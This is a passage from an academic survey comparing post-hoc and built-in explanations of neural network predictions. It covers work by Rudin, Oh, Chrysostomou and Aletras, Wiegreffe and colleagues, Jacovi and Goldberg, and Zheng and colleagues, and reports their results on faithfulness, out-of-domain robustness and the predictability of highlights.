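Post-hoc methods work on models that people already use. A hospital can investigate an error by its diagnostic network without replacing the network or changing its accuracy. If a more readable model is less accurate, switching to it would lead to more wrong diagnoses. Investigators can also return to the same prediction with new questions. However, post-hoc methods often disagree with each other, and some can be fooled.

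*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies directly to Rudin. Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations, but argues that interpretable models are too. A short list of rules simplifies the world much as an explanation simplifies a network. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know are partly inaccurate, so an explanation can be useful without being completely true. Oh's standard, "bounded factivity", is that an explanation should be true within limits that its users know and state.

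The comparison isn't quite fair to Rudin. If a list of rules describes the world badly, its predictions will often be wrong, and people will notice. But a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe a network even if all the network's predictions are right. Someone who uses such an explanation to learn about the world also depends on two approximations, since the network may be wrong about the world and the explanation may be wrong about the network.

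Oh's defense is most convincing when an explanation is only the start of an investigation. Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue, and used attention and attribution scores to see which structures mattered. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, but the best network relied on other types of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances between them and found that, after accounting for age, sex and body weight, the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. This doesn't prove that fat cells harm the islets, but the measurement holds even if the attribution scores misdescribed the network, so a bad explanation would only have wasted some of the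 researchers' time.

A defendant or a loan applicant usually can't follow up on an explanation like this. Oh limits the argument to scientific research on accessible models, relies on one case study, and doesn't settle how to measure whether an explanation stays within its limits.

In a later paper, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't show how the world works. Suppose a model predicts every storm from barometer readings. A faithful explanation would name the barometer, but holding its needle still wouldn't prevent a storm. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test against experiments or established theory. The same seems to be true of built-in explanations. Rudin's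 rules may predict arrests well, but they don't show that being young causes people to commit crimes.

Both approaches also involve hard computations. Oh cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that finding concise, faithful explanations of a network is typically NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases. Rudin acknowledges that finding the best interpretable model is also hard in general. CORELS still solved the Florida problem in under a minute, so worst-case hardness doesn't rule out good results on real data.

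### Tests on new kinds of text

Models often have to work on texts that differ from their training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested built-in and post-hoc explanations on such texts. They trained models to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind, such as movie reviews, and tested them on other kinds without retraining. They used six datasets in 12 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data.

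They compared each select-then-predict model with a network of the same type that read full texts. The table shows macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five of the combinations. The FRESH results are for the version that selects words by attention weight multiplied by gradient.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full text, BiLSTM | Bastings and colleagues | Full text, BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
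| Sentences from movie reviews | Yelp reviews | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Full movie reviews | Yelp reviews | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp reviews | Sentences from movie reviews | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp reviews | Full movie reviews | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Groceries on Amazon | Musical instruments on Amazon | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |

Bastings and colleagues' model did not differ significantly from the full-text network in nine of the 12 combinations. FRESH matched its full-text network in five, and only with the two best ways of scoring words. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models are usable on new kinds of text.

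The result is encouraging, but "no significant difference" is a modest standard, because with only five training runs per model the test could miss moderate losses. In one combination, the full-text network scored only 41.0, below the score of about 50 that a coin flip would get if the two labels were equally common. The models trained on Yelp lost a lot of accuracy by selecting words. The share of words a selector kept also depended on its training data. A selector trained on Yelp reviews kept 14.1% of the words in sentences from movie reviews, while one trained on those sentences kept 56.8%.

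For post-hoc explanations, Chrysostomou and Aletras expected faithfulness scores to fall on unfamiliar texts, but they often rose. These are comprehensiveness scores for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews, adjusted so that they lie between 0 and 1 and higher is better:

| Tested on | Random words | DeepLift | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Sentences from movie reviews | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
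| Full movie reviews | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The score for DeepLift, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on an empty input, rises from 0.16 to 0.23 on unfamiliar texts. The score for randomly chosen words rises by the same amount, and DeepLift's lead over them is 0.04 in every row. Both scores probably rose because the classifier's predictions were easier to disturb on unfamiliar texts. In another combination, random words scored 0.27, as high as one attribution method and higher than two others. Multiplying attention by its gradient beat random words every time, so post-hoc methods don't all fail on new texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting the score for random words too.

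### Reasons that aren't in the input

Highlights suit reviews because the reasons for a label are in the text. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) studies questions for which this often isn't true. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the correct choice is "have fun". The written explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. No highlight, whether built-in or post-hoc, can include that fact, because the question doesn't mention it.

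A built-in explanation for such a question therefore has to be free text. Wiegreffe and colleagues built an explain-first model like that of Camburu and colleagues, but on multiple-choice questions their second network sees the possible answers as well as the explanation. They compared it with a single network that outputs an answer and an explanation together, and with one that only answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on sentence pairs from *e-SNLI* and on two versions of a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

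| Model | Sentence pairs | Everyday knowledge, three choices | Everyday knowledge, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Answer and explanation together | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Explanation first, answer from the explanation alone | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

On questions about everyday knowledge, the built-in design's accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower than that of the network that only answered, and 10 to 11 points lower than that of the network that produced an answer and an explanation together. It also used twice as many parameters as either.

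Poor explanations caused only part of the loss. Given explanations written by people, the second network got 68.6% of the five-choice questions right, while a network that also saw the question got 80.8%. People normally write explanations for readers who know the question, so their explanations leave out information that the second network needs. On the sentence pairs, where annotators were told to write explanations that made sense by themselves, seeing the input added only about one point.

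These networks are small by current standards, so the exact losses may not apply to newer models. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer can still use the question when they answer. This avoids this loss, but it also means that the answer is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the explanation.

Producing the answer and explanation together gives no such guarantee either. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore tested whether the two were at least connected. They added noise to the input to see whether both got worse at similar noise levels, and they compared which input words influenced each. The network did well on both tests. Such a connection is necessary for a faithful explanation but not enough, because two outputs can depend on the same words even if one doesn't describe the reasons for the other.

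### What readers can do with a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for a highlight. A person can dispute a decision, either because the model ignored something important or because the highlighted words don't support the result. A developer can debug the model by checking whether it selected the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can decide how much to trust the model's advice based on whether the highlight makes sense.

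A developer debugging a select-then-predict model can trace a wrong selection to the selector and a wrong conclusion from good evidence to the predictor, unless the selector computes the answer itself and encodes it in the words it selects. A post-hoc highlight doesn't separate the two kinds of error as clearly, but the developer can delete a passage and run the model again to see whether it mattered. A person who wants to dispute a decision usually can't run this test without help from the model's owner.

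People who take advice from a model are the easiest to mislead, since a highlight that looks sensible can increase their trust even if it has little to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to train models to give convincing explanations. The user wants to understand the decision rather than be persuaded that it is right. If the decision is wrong, a persuasive explanation brings an innocent mistake closer to deception.

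European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions so that they can dispute them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22). The information that the credit agency had given her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of a system doesn't remove the duty to explain it. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, but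 the ruling doesn't require a model with built-in explanations. Running an existing model again with different data, which is a post-hoc method, can show how the result would change.

### The intentions that readers assume

People readily attribute intentions to things that have none. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants described moving geometric shapes as if they had feelings and goals. If a translation program always makes doctors male, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg call this "social attribution" and argue that an explanation can mislead people even if it correctly describes the steps of a computation, because readers assume the wrong intention behind them.

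Readers can take a highlight to be a summary of the important parts of a text, chosen before making a decision, or evidence marked afterwards to support one. A select-then-predict model doesn't guarantee either. The selector may have computed the answer before selecting anything, so the highlight isn't necessarily a neutral summary. It also isn't evidence for a decision the model has already made, because the official prediction comes after the selection.

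Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the full text and predicts a label.
2. The selector picks words that support this label.
3. The predictor reads only those words, and the highlight is acceptable if it predicts the same label again.

This method is post-hoc because the model predicts without the highlight. Selecting words can't make the model less accurate, and the selector can't pass the answer to the predictor, because the prediction already exists. The reader may treat the highlight as evidence for the prediction, and the last step checks that the highlight is sufficient.

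Many highlights can pass this check, so Jacovi and Goldberg look for ones that explain why the model chose one label over another. In one example, a model classified a news report about a lawsuit against the retailer Best Buy as science and technology, but the correct topic was business. A reader could highlight the words that seem to indicate business and ask why the model didn't choose that topic. When given only those words, the model predicted business. A changed highlight that brings back the science and technology prediction can then show what made the difference.

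The check shows that the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, but not that they caused it. In the example of the movie review that a model labels negative because of "Iran", a highlight of "disappointed" would pass if the model also labeled that word alone negative. This doesn't contradict Jacovi and Goldberg, who don't claim that their highlights contain everything the predictor used. But a reader who wants to dispute the decision still wouldn't find out about "Iran".

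Zheng and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that the main problem is a selector that nobody understands, but disagree about the solution. They object that the verification step uses texts with missing words, which are out-of-distribution, so the predictor's response may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by using a predictor like BERT, which first learned by filling in missing words, and by including randomly highlighted texts in its later training. This brings such inputs closer to the training data, though carefully selected words may still differ from random ones.

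Zheng and colleagues want to keep selection before prediction. The selector should collect all the relevant evidence without favoring an answer, and the predictor should weigh it. To confirm that a selector does this, people would have to understand how it chooses words.

### How predictable the highlights are

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people can understand how two select-then-predict models choose words. Lei and colleagues designed one of the models, and Bastings and colleagues designed the other. Both models rated sentences from movie reviews on a five-point scale and selected about a quarter of the words.

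The researchers replaced one word at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". They used BERT to find words that fit the sentence and a dictionary database to confirm that these words were related to the original. Graduate students checked 100 of the changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same. They thought the original highlight was still adequate for all 91.

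Zheng and colleagues counted only word replacements that didn't change the model's prediction. The highlight still changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings and colleagues' design and in 22.6% for Lei and colleagues' design. For Lei and colleagues' design, 78.3% of the differences were at the replaced word, compared with only 29.6% for Bastings and colleagues' design, where the others were often five or more words away. The unstable highlights were spread over many sentences, so a few unusual sentences can't explain them.

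Most of these differences were small. When a highlight changed, it gained or lost only one word in about three quarters of cases for Bastings and colleagues' design and about 95% for Lei and colleagues'. Bastings and colleagues' model can select a word partly, and Zheng and colleagues counted any value above zero as selected, so a shift from 0 to 0.01 would count as a change even though it would hardly affect the predictor. An unstable highlight is still faithful in that it shows which words the predictor received. But the instability makes the selector harder to understand, because the replaced word had no clear relationship to the words whose selection changed.

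In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning looked at ten examples of how a model's highlights changed when a word was replaced. They then saw 20 new sentence pairs, each with two possible sets of highlights, and had to say which set came from the model. Together they got 45 of 80 answers right. Someone guessing at random would get 40 right on average, and at least 45 right about 16% of the time. Some participants thought they had noticed patterns in grammar or unusual words, but this didn't help them.

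Ten examples aren't much to learn from, and the two options could be very similar, so people might still be able to predict a selector's broader behavior. Zheng and colleagues also didn't give participants the same task with post-hoc highlights. Such highlights may be no more predictable, since many popular post-hoc methods failed to give stable explanations in tests by Wei and colleagues that Oh cites.
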